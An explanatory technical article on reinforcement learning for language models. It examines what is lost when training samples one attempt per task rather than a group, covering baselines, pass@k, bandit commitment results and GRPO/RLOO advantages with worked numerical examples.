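# Exploration in single-rollout reinforcement learning for language models: what is lost by sampling one attempt per task

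## What is single-rollout reinforcement learning, and how does it differ from sampling a group?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks rather than on correct answers to copy. The model produces an answer, and the training system scores it and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In single-rollout training, the model attempts a task once before each adjustment. In group sampling, it attempts the same task several times, for instance eight, and the algorithm compares the attempts.

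### One training update

An update begins with a batch of tasks from a training set. A task, which many papers call a prompt or query, may be a maths question or a software bug. The model samples a response to each task one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Two runs on the same task can therefore produce different solutions. One complete response is called a rollout, or attempt. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a code interpreter, the rollout is the whole trajectory from the first message to the end of the task, including every tool call.

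The response then receives a score, called the reward. For maths and code, a program usually checks the final answer against the known one or runs tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. When no program can judge the response, a reward model (a second network, trained on human preferences) scores it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the adjustment that follows as the direction to move the model's parameters to make the sampled response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch, and this often continues for thousands of batches.

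The model learns only from responses it has sampled. A response it never samples gets no score, and an update can change that response's probability only as a side effect of changing the probabilities of others.

### The policy gradient, the baseline and the advantage

Researchers call the model in this role a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to task $x$. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, take the expected reward as the goal of training. For each task it is a sum over every possible response, with each reward weighted by the probability of that response:

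$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward $R$ over tasks drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses the policy samples for them. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward on a single task is the success probability $p$, the chance that one attempt solves it, so $J$ is the average of $p$ over tasks.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because the possible responses are far too many to list. The policy gradient makes it possible to improve $J$ from samples alone:

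$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns a sum over all possible responses into an average over the responses that the policy produces. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) samples some responses, computes the bracketed term for each and takes a step in the average direction. One response to one task gives an estimate that is right on average, so sampling a single attempt per task is valid. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) revived REINFORCE for language models. Because the reward arrives only at the end, it treated the entire response as one action, which gives every token the same weight.

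Being right on average does not make any single estimate good. The reward jumps between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next, and the gradient jumps with it. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, an estimate of the reward to be expected on the task:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

The advantage, $A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x)$, measures how much better or worse the attempt did than expected. If the policy solves a task nine times in ten and the baseline is 0.9, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and changes the model little, while a failure has an advantage of −0.9. If the policy solves the task once in ten and the baseline is 0.1, a success has an advantage of 0.9 and a failure −0.1. Without a baseline, every success would be weighted by 1 and every failure by 0, so failures would contribute nothing directly to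 the update.

Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $b(x)$ does not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's own responses is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by $b(x)$. Xu and Ding give the true expected reward as the best baseline, which for 0/1 rewards is $p$. In practice $p$ is unknown and shifts as the policy changes, so the training system has to estimate it.

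When a task is sampled several times, the baseline can be estimated from the group's own rewards. The leave-one-out method that Ahmadian and colleagues tested compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used group method, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. With only one attempt, the group mean is that attempt's own reward, so the difference is always zero. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs single rollouts with a critic, a trained network that predicts the reward. Other baselines need less computation. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a moving average of all rewards so far, and Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success probability for each task. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests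 a deliberately minimal version with no baseline, which uses the raw 0/1 reward from one attempt at each of 32 tasks per update.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Evaluations usually report pass@1, the chance that one attempt solves a task, averaged over a set of tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. For a single task with success probability $p$ and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

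Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the measure its standard form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which tested Codex, an early model for writing Python. The paper includes three example problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to nearly 1 on the first problem and about 0.77 on the second, but only about 0.04 on the third. Even with a hundred attempts, the chance on the third is only about 0.39. Codex solved 28.8% of the full set of 164 test problems with one sample each, and the figure rose to 70.2% in a version of the test with 100 samples per problem.

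To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew $m$ samples per problem (they used 200), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed $1 - \binom{m-c}{k} / \binom{m}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. Putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives an estimate that is too low on average.

The $k$ in pass@k is the number of attempts allowed per task in evaluation, and it is independent of the group size $n$ used in training. An evaluator can therefore measure pass@100 on a model trained with one attempt per task. Comparing pass@100 with pass@1 is informative because a method may raise pass@1 by making the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve (sharpening) without changing the number of tasks it can solve at least occasionally (coverage).

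### The sampling budget

More attempts per task cost more computing, so a fair comparison has to account for where the attempts go. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, split the total number of attempts in a run into three factors:

$$C = B \times n \times M$$

$B$ is the number of tasks per update, $n$ the number of attempts at each task, and $M$ the number of updates. Sampling is measured in attempts because nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a model will generate in training. As a result, a long agent run counts the same as a two-line answer.

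Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide a concrete case. Their single-rollout runs used 128 attempts per update, one at each of 128 tasks. The GRPO runs beside them also used 128, eight at each of 16 tasks. To see what the difference does over time, suppose that both runs last 1,000 updates and draw evenly on 12,800 tasks (round numbers chosen for illustration):

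| | One attempt per task | Eight attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per update, $B$ | 128 | 16 |
| Attempts per task in an update, $n$ | 1 | 8 |
| Updates, $M$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total attempts, $C$ | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Average visits to each task | 10 | 1.25 |
| Average attempts at each task over the run | 10 | 10 |

Each task gets ten attempts whether $n = 1$ or $n = 8$. With $n = 1$ they come from ten successive versions of the model, while with $n = 8$ most come from the same version. At a fixed budget, the choice of $n$ therefore also affects when in training each task's attempts are made.

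Many experiments do not hold the budget fixed. If a researcher keeps $B$ at 32 and raises $n$ from 1 to 8, each update uses eight times as many attempts, and a better result may come from the extra sampling as much as from the grouping. This increase is easy to miss because Hou and colleagues use "batch size" for the number of attempts, while Xie and colleagues use it for the number of tasks.

### What "single rollout" can mean

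Researchers use the phrase, or settings that look like it, for three different arrangements.

Single-rollout training most commonly means one attempt per task per update ($n = 1$), and the term has that meaning below unless otherwise noted. The same task often returns in a later update, and Xu and Ding's running estimate for each task would have little use if it didn't.

A stricter arrangement allows only one attempt per task in the entire run, so the model has no later chance to find what that attempt missed. The number of visits to a task in a run is a separate choice from the number of attempts at it per update. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Cursor's coding agent on a group of attempts for each task, without ever training on the same task twice.

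In the remaining arrangement, the system generates several responses but computes the gradient from only one. ReMax, an algorithm that *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) reviews, generates one extra response by always taking the most probable token, and uses its reward as the baseline for the sampled response. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues sampled eight attempts per task, trained on the first, and used the other seven only to compute its GRPO advantage. The setting labelled "1" in their comparison of 1 to 64 rollouts works the same way, so it generates eight attempts but learns from one. If the first attempt fails and the fifth succeeds, the update makes the failed response less likely but does not directly make the successful one more likely.

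Xie and colleagues also tried a similar-looking replay variant, which belongs with ordinary $n = 1$ training because each update samples only one new attempt. The variant compares that attempt with seven stored results from earlier visits to the same task.

### Why anyone samples only once

One motive for sampling a single attempt is to save computation. When all attempts in a group receive the same reward, each equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the chance of this at about 43% for a group of eight attempts at a task that the policy solves nine times in ten. The system still has to generate and check all eight. The model would not learn much from one attempt at such an easy task either, but that attempt would take an eighth as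 much computation. However, if a critic replaces the group, the extra network roughly doubles the memory that training needs, as Hou and colleagues note.

Long agent runs make groups harder to schedule. Hou and colleagues let their coding agents take up to 300 turns, and some rollouts finish long before others. A group can't be used for training until its slowest rollout finishes. Many training systems are now asynchronous, meaning they update the model while other rollouts are still in progress. By the time the slowest rollout finishes, the group's early rollouts come from an outdated version of the model, and training on them is less stable. A single rollout can enter training as soon as it ends, so it avoids this delay.

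A model that learns from live use may get only one attempt per task. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The programmer reacts only to the suggestion shown, and the company cannot replay the moment to test a group of alternatives. The model therefore has to learn from many different requests instead of repeated attempts at the same one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that training Cursor's coding agent on user responses is noisy and needs large batches before progress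 shows.

### Noise or lost strategies

The mathematics above gives some support to the view that training with $n = 1$ only adds noise, rather than losing good strategies. If the baseline adds no bias, the expected gradient is the same whether 128 attempts go to 128 tasks or to 16. If noise is the only drawback, a better baseline, a larger batch or a longer run can make up for it.

But each update in a run changes the policy that makes the next attempt. Suppose a task has a good strategy that turns up once in 200 attempts. One attempt misses it 99.5% of the time, and a group of eight still misses it 96% of the time. By the time the task comes up again, updates from other tasks may have made the strategy more common, or so rare that the remaining visits never find it. A better baseline cannot help find it, because it only changes the weight of responses that the model did produce. In experiments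 with groups of eight or more, Cheng and colleagues found that more attempts per task reduced the noise in the gradient and, on hard problems, also turned up rare successes. Whether a group does better than a single rollout seems to depend on the kind of task. When Bai and colleagues compared GRPO with a single-rollout method, GRPO led for most of training on maths problems answered in one go. On problems that called for a Python tool, the single-rollout method started behind and finished slightly ahead.

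## How can one attempt per task leave a better strategy undiscovered?

A policy can miss a better strategy in three ways. It may never sample the strategy. It may sample the strategy but receive a reward that does not distinguish it from the usual approach. Or earlier updates may have made the strategy so rare that later attempts are unlikely to produce it. More attempts raise the chance of sampling the strategy, and a better baseline can slow the decline in its probability until the policy samples it.

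A strategy here is a set of responses that solve a task in the same way, such as all the proofs by induction that a model might write for one maths question. Its probability, $q$, is the sum of the probabilities of those responses.

### The chance of sampling a rare strategy

The discovery probability is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts uses the strategy. If the policy stays fixed and the attempts are independent, it has the same form as pass@k, with $q$ in place of the success probability $p$:

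$$P(\text{at least one sample}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Strategy's probability, $q$ | $n = 1$ | $n = 8$ | $n = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

The values of $q$ and $p$ can differ greatly. A policy may already solve a task 60% of the time with one method but try a more reliable method with a probability of only 0.02. Discovery then means finding the more reliable method rather than a first success.

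A single-rollout run may return to the task, so the fair comparison is between one group of eight and eight separate visits. If the strategy has probability $q_t$ at visit $t$, the chance of sampling it at least once is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{8} (1-q_t)$$

When $q_t$ stays at 0.02, the chance of discovery is 15%, the same as for a group of eight. If $q_t$ starts at 0.02 and halves between visits, the chance drops to about 4%. If it grows by a quarter between visits, perhaps because training on other tasks favours the same method, the chance rises to about 34%, more than twice the group's. Single attempts are therefore worse at discovery only when the updates between visits make the strategy rarer.

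### Two strategies, one attempt at a time

A small example shows how that can happen even when the gradient is right on average. Suppose a policy has only two strategies for a task. Strategy A has probability 0.98 and always earns a reward of 0.6. Strategy B has probability 0.02 and always earns 1. The policy stores one number for each strategy, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models also use to choose tokens:

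$$\pi_B = \frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

The difference $\theta_B - \theta_A$ equals $\log(\pi_B/\pi_A)$, the log-odds of B. It starts at about −3.9, and B becomes more likely whenever it rises.

With a step size of 1, a policy-gradient update from one attempt changes the log-odds of B by $-2\pi_B$ times the advantage if the attempt used A, and by $+2\pi_A$ times the advantage if it used B. Without a baseline, the advantage is the reward, so an attempt with A lowers B's log-odds by 2 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.024, and an attempt with B raises them by 2 × 0.98 × 1 = 1.96. The best baseline is the expected reward, 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.608, which gives A an advantage of −0.008 and B an advantage of 0.392.

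| Change in the log-odds of B | Attempt uses A (98% of the time) | Attempt uses B (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | −0.024 | +1.96 | +0.0157 |
| Exact baseline, 0.608 | +0.0003 | +0.768 | +0.0157 |

The average update is the same in both rows because, as the previous section explained, a baseline doesn't change it. But without a baseline, 98% of updates make B, the better strategy, less likely. The average is positive only because the rare updates from attempts that use B are about 80 times as large as the others.

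A training run follows one sequence of samples, which can differ from the average. Suppose the policy updates on this task 50 times without a baseline. There is about a 51% chance that all 50 attempts use A, in which case B's probability falls from 2% to 0.9%. If B's probability stayed at 2%, the chance of missing it 50 times would be 36%. Finding B with 99% probability would take 228 attempts at a constant 2%, but it takes about 10,000 when B's probability falls after each attempt that uses A.

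The exact baseline removes this drift without extra samples, so B's probability stays at about 2% after 50 attempts with A. However, the policy still samples B in only about 2% of attempts, and a single sample of B then raises its probability to only about 4%, compared with about 13% without a baseline.

### When a success does not show which strategy is better

In the example, A always earns 0.6 and B always earns 1, so the reward is enough to tell which strategy was used. But rewards in maths and code are usually 0 or 1. Suppose instead that A solves the task 60% of the time and B solves it every time. The average rewards are the same, but a success now earns 1 with either strategy.

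With the exact baseline of 0.608, every success has an advantage of 0.392. A successful attempt with A lowers B's log-odds by about 0.016, and a failed attempt with A raises them by about 0.024. Successes with A make up 59% of all attempts, so most updates still make B less likely, although the average change in B's log-odds is +0.0157. Even with a perfect baseline, the policy depends on A's failures and on rare samples of B to shift probability towards the better strategy.

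*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves a general version of this contrast for a related algorithm, the natural policy gradient. When each option's reward is fixed and the baseline is the policy's exact expected reward, no update lowers the expected reward. With noisy rewards and a suitably small step, this guarantee holds only on average, because a good option can draw a bad reward and a bad option a good one.

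One success with B is also weak evidence that B is better. Strategy A would succeed six times in a row with probability $0.6^6$, or about 5%, so even six straight successes with B would be only modest evidence. If the policy chooses B 2% of the time, collecting six samples of it takes 300 attempts on average. The algorithm only adjusts probabilities after each reward and doesn't track each strategy's success rate, so a short run of lucky successes with A can outweigh B's advantage before the policy has used B more than once or twice.

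### Early commitment in bandits

Researchers have studied this problem in bandits, which are decision problems where the learner chooses among a fixed set of options, called arms or actions, without knowing their average rewards. Training on one task is a bandit in which every possible response is an arm. The theoretical work mostly uses a few arms with a separate parameter for each, which makes it possible to prove whether a policy finds the best arm.

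In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that a baseline affects where training ends up as well as the variance of the gradient. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which they call committal behaviour. Most rewards fall below a high baseline, so the policy moves away from its recent choices and keeps trying others.

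To separate this effect from variance, Chung and colleagues used a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the best arm less than 1% of the time and the worst arm about 88% of the time. They computed the baseline that minimises variance, then raised or lowered it by 0.5, which increases the variance by the same amount in either direction. With the raised baseline, all fifteen runs they plotted reached the best arm. With the lowered baseline and with the minimum-variance baseline itself, some runs settled on the arm worth 0.7. The minimum-variance baseline can lie below 0.7, and then every sample of the second-best arm makes that arm more likely. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards avoids this, because only the best arm then has a positive advantage. In the two-strategy example, the exact baseline of 0.608 is between the two rewards, 0.6 and 1.

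Those experiments used the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for its effect on the policy's probabilities. In a bandit, this means dividing the step by the probability of the sampled arm. The method underlies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1 and ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy ended up on the arm worth nothing in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. In a small maze whose best goal was in the furthest room, agents with low baselines also tended to settle on poor routes.

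*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a committal rate, which measures how quickly an algorithm commits to an action. Suppose the algorithm samples the same action $a$ at every step. Its committal rate for $a$ is the largest $\alpha$ for which the total probability of all other actions, $1-\pi_t(a)$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$. An algorithm that is certain to find the best action must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse action.

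The chance that a policy repeats a bad action forever is the product of that action's probabilities at every step. If the probability left for other actions shrinks like $1/t$, the product is zero, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. This is the case for the ordinary softmax policy gradient, which has a committal rate of exactly 1. If the probability left shrinks exponentially, as it can for the natural policy gradient without a baseline, the product is positive and some runs never try anything else. The committal rate is then infinite.

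In the two-strategy example, ten attempts with A lower B's probability from 2% to 1.6% under the ordinary gradient without a baseline. Under the natural gradient with the same step size, they lower it to about 0.005%, and the policy has about a 96% chance of never sampling B, however long it trains.

Sampling a group of attempts does not remove this risk. A larger group makes an unbroken run of bad samples less likely, but still possible. Mei and colleagues assumed one sample per update and noiseless rewards, but they noted that their results also hold for any fixed number of samples per update. They also proved that an algorithm that can settle on an action faster than at a rate of $1/t$ must sometimes settle on the wrong one, unless it has outside information about which actions are good. Running the algorithm about $\log(1/\delta)$ times independently and keeping the best run is enough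 to reduce the chance of failure to $\delta$.

### Why eventual success may come too late

Learning from one sample at a time can be sound despite these failures. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the standard softmax policy gradient, with a small enough constant step size, finds the best arm with probability 1, even with one sample per update and no baseline. No arm's probability can fall faster than in proportion to $1/t$, so the policy samples every arm infinitely often, which they call weak exploration. The gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

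However, the constant in that rate can be very large when the policy initially has a low probability of choosing the best arm. Mei and colleagues constructed a problem in which the policy makes almost no progress for a period inversely proportional to that starting probability. They also saw such plateaus in simulations with ten arms and noisy rewards, where the best arm's starting probability was 0.03 or 0.02.

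In the same simulations, a baseline equal to the average of all past rewards did worse than no baseline. The policy mostly sampled a mediocre arm, so the average settled near that arm's reward. When the policy sampled the best arm, that arm's advantage was small, so its probability rose less than it would have without a baseline. The same thing happens in the two-strategy example, where the exact baseline cuts the gain from sampling B from 1.96 to 0.768. A baseline therefore speeds up discovery only if the drift it prevents would have slowed discovery more than the reduced gain does.

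*Small steps no more* (2025) extended the convergence proof to any constant step size. It also tested four step sizes on a four-armed bandit, with ten runs of a million steps each. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At 100, one run was still far from the best reward after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. In these four runs, the policy had come to choose a worse arm almost every time. The proof guarantees that they will eventually recover, but not that they will do so in a useful amount of time.

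A task in the previous section's illustrative run received ten visits, too few for a guarantee about infinitely many samples to matter. But a language model may do better than the bandit results suggest in other ways. Its tasks share parameters, so practice on one problem can make a useful method more common on another, which cannot happen when every arm has its own parameter. One attempt per update can also use samples efficiently when the good response is not rare. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found that a LLaMA model needed about 200 rounds to learn its training tasks with one attempt per round and about 100 with four, so training with one attempt per round used about half as many samples.

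### When the average gradient itself is close to zero

So far, the average gradient has pointed the right way and the trouble has come from individual samples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified a separate obstacle. They proved that the expected gradient for a task is close to zero whenever the policy's responses to it earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is poor:

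$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward on task $x$, $L$ is the response length in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. If the policy almost always fails a task, $\sigma$ is close to zero and so is the gradient.

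The two-strategy example shows the same effect. The average change in B's log-odds is $2\pi_A\pi_B$ times the difference in reward. This change is 0.0157 when B has probability 0.02, but would be only about 0.00016 if B had probability 0.0002. A larger group of attempts would make the estimate of this average more accurate but would not increase the average itself. So slow progress on a hard task is not always due to a lack of samples.

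Razin and colleagues looked for such tasks in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which the model's rewards were low and almost identical, and reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. Progress was also very slow in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which these inputs contribute almost nothing. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for keeping the policy varied did not solve it either.

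Reinforcement learning worked after a short phase of supervised training on correct answers. On some datasets, using 1% of the inputs for this phase was enough to reach 96% of the reward obtained with the full set. The supervised phase made good answers common enough for the model's rewards to differ, which gave reinforcement learning a gradient to follow.

### How an update can lower the probability of correct answers it did not sample

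In the two-strategy example, B lost probability because training rewarded a worse strategy. A correct answer can also lose probability when training rewards another correct answer. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed this with an equation for how much probability moves between correct and incorrect answers in one update.

Their analysis treats the answer as a single token from a vocabulary in which some tokens are correct and the rest are incorrect. The policy gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ through a softmax over parameters $z_i$. It draws $N$ tokens. Each correct token in the sample has reward $R_c \ge 0$, each incorrect one has $R_w \le 0$, and every token outside the sample counts as 0. The update follows the gradient of the sum of $R_i p_i$, divided by $N$. With step size $\eta$, the parameter of token $j$ changes by

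$$\Delta z_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\,p_j\,(R_j - S_R), \qquad S_R = \sum_{i} R_i\,p_i$$

A token outside the sample has $R_j = 0$, so its parameter changes by $-\eta\,p_j S_R/N$. If the sampled rewards are positive overall, the update lowers the parameters of all unsampled tokens, correct or not, with larger decreases for more probable tokens.

To find the effect on correct answers as a whole, Liu and colleagues converted these changes into changes in probability, using $\Delta p_i = p_i(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j \Delta z_j)$, and added them up over the correct tokens. Let $Q_{pos}$ be the total probability of correct tokens and $Q_{neg}$ that of incorrect ones. Then

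$$\Delta Q_{pos} = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(R_c - S_R)\,Q_{neg}\,A_2 + (S_R - R_w)\,Q_{pos}\,B_2 + S_R\,(Q_{pos}\,U_{neg,2} - Q_{neg}\,U_{pos,2})\Big]$$

$A_2$ is the sum of squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens, and $B_2$ is the same sum for the sampled incorrect tokens. $U_{pos,2}$ and $U_{neg,2}$ are the corresponding sums for correct and incorrect tokens outside the sample. The terms with $A_2$ and $B_2$ are never negative, so rewarding sampled correct tokens and penalising sampled incorrect ones never hurts. The term multiplied by $S_R$ can have either sign. It is negative when the sampled rewards are positive overall and the unsampled correct probability is concentrated in a few likely tokens while the unsampled incorrect probability is spread thinly.

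With one sample, the probability lost by an unsampled correct token can exceed the probability gained by the sampled one. Suppose that one correct token has probability 0.1, another has 0.4, and the remaining 0.5 is spread over a very large number of incorrect tokens. The policy samples the token with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of 1. To first order, with a step size of 1, that token gains 0.0097 and the other correct token loses 0.0132. The total probability of a correct answer falls by 0.0035, although the only attempt was correct. With one sample, this update differs only in size from an ordinary policy-gradient update without a baseline, so the example also applies to ordinary single-rollout training. Averaged over all possible samples, the update still favours correct answers.

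More samples reduce the risk because they leave fewer likely tokens outside the sample. A token with probability $p$ escapes all $N$ draws with probability $(1-p)^N$, so its expected contribution to the unsampled sums is

$$p^2(1-p)^N$$

A token's contribution to the sum falls as $N$ grows. For a token with probability $p = 0.02$, it is 0.00039 with one draw, 0.00034 with eight and 0.00011 with 64. For a given $N$, the contribution is largest at $p = 2/(N+2)$, which is 0.2 for eight draws and about 0.004 for 512. The tokens that contribute most are likely enough to add to the sum but rare enough that the sample may miss them. A very rare token adds almost nothing, so a large $N$ can secure the total probability of correct answers without sampling the rarest ones.

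Liu and colleagues also point out that the uncertain part of the equation disappears when $S_R$ is close to zero, which happens if sampled successes and failures balance. A single attempt has only one reward and nothing to balance it, so $S_R$ is close to zero only if the sampled token's probability or reward is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the analysis in a simulation with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Correct tokens received a reward of +1 and all others −1. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulated policy drew $N$ tokens (4, 8, 16, 512 or 51,200), subtracted the average reward of the draw as a baseline and updated its parameters. With larger $N$, the total probability of correct tokens grew faster and more steadily, and more of the individual correct tokens gained probability. Some correct tokens lost probability when $N$ was small, but none did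 at the largest $N$.

The simulation supports the mechanism but does not show that large groups are the best use of a fixed budget. Every setting ran for 1,000 updates, so the run with $N$ = 51,200 drew 12,800 times as many samples as the run with $N$ = 4. The simulation also did not test $N$ = 1, because its baseline rules that out.

The theorem covers only one small update to one token, with no baseline subtracted. A real solution may contain thousands of tokens, and an early token is often neither correct nor incorrect in itself. The update also multiplies each sampled reward by the token's probability, although the sampling already favours probable tokens, so rare correct tokens contribute less than they would in the ordinary policy gradient. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for large groups. In one run, they raised $N$ from 16 to 512, and a language model that had stopped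 improving began to improve again.

### Correct solutions that become rarer in language models

In a language model, an update on one task also changes the probability of solutions to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximated this effect for a small step size $\eta$. After training on response $y$ to task $x$, the log-probability of response $y'$ to another task $x'$ changes by about

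$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much the responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. Rewarding one response makes the other more likely if the product is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nguyen and colleagues call it negative interference when a success on one task makes a correct solution to the other less likely in this way.

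To observe this in practice, they trained language models on about 40,000 maths problems. They also collected four responses per problem from the original model and found that the correct ones became less likely as training went on. In the run they describe in most detail, the model's average pass@1 on four maths benchmarks rose, but after about 300 steps its coverage, measured by pass@256, fell below that of the original model. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger negative interference went with larger falls in pass@128.

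Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the policy learning from its own samples. If a correct solution is already common, the policy samples it and training rewards it, which makes it more common. On problems where the correct solution is rare, the policy mostly samples confident wrong answers, which provide little information about the right one. Updates from easier problems may make the correct solution even rarer.

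These models were trained with GRPO, which samples attempts in groups, so group sampling did not prevent the loss. Without a single-rollout run for comparison, we can't tell whether training with one attempt per task would have lost more. Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that it might, because increasing the number of attempts per problem reduced interference between problems in their experiments.

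## What does a group of attempts add to the policy gradient?

A group of attempts at one task gives the training algorithm a baseline for that task without a critic or a record of earlier visits. The group also makes each update less noisy and lets the algorithm compare successful and failed responses to the same task. If the objective is plain expected reward, the group does not change the average direction of the update. GRPO departs from that objective because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight.

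### The leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), the method that Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models, scores each attempt against the average reward of the others. In a group of $n$ attempts, attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The update multiplies each attempt's advantage by $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the parameter direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely, and averages the products over the group. Because each attempt's baseline excludes its own reward, the gradient estimate is unbiased, as Lambert notes.

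Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recognised the group gradient as a U-statistic, a kind of average over all the pairs in a sample. Collecting the terms of the RLOO update pair by pair makes this visible:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

A pair of attempts with the same reward adds nothing to the policy gradient. A pair with one success and one failure moves the policy towards the successful response and away from the failed one. A group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs. If four attempts succeed, 16 of those pairs have one success and one failure, and if only one succeeds, seven do.

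Whatever two responses have in common cancels in $s_i - s_j$. If a success and a failure begin with the same three lines, the pair's update comes only from the text after those lines. When the policy makes a single attempt, the opening lines receive the same advantage as the rest of the response, and their contribution cancels only on average over many attempts.

However, comparing attempts by reward alone does not distinguish a success with the better strategy from a lucky success with the worse one.

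### GRPO on a group of eight with one success

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a critic. It sampled 64 responses to each question and computed the advantage from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The success is 0.875 above the mean and each of the seven failures is 0.125 below it, so the standard deviation is

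$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8}} \approx 0.331$$

The success therefore has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure has −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38.

| Method | Success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 |

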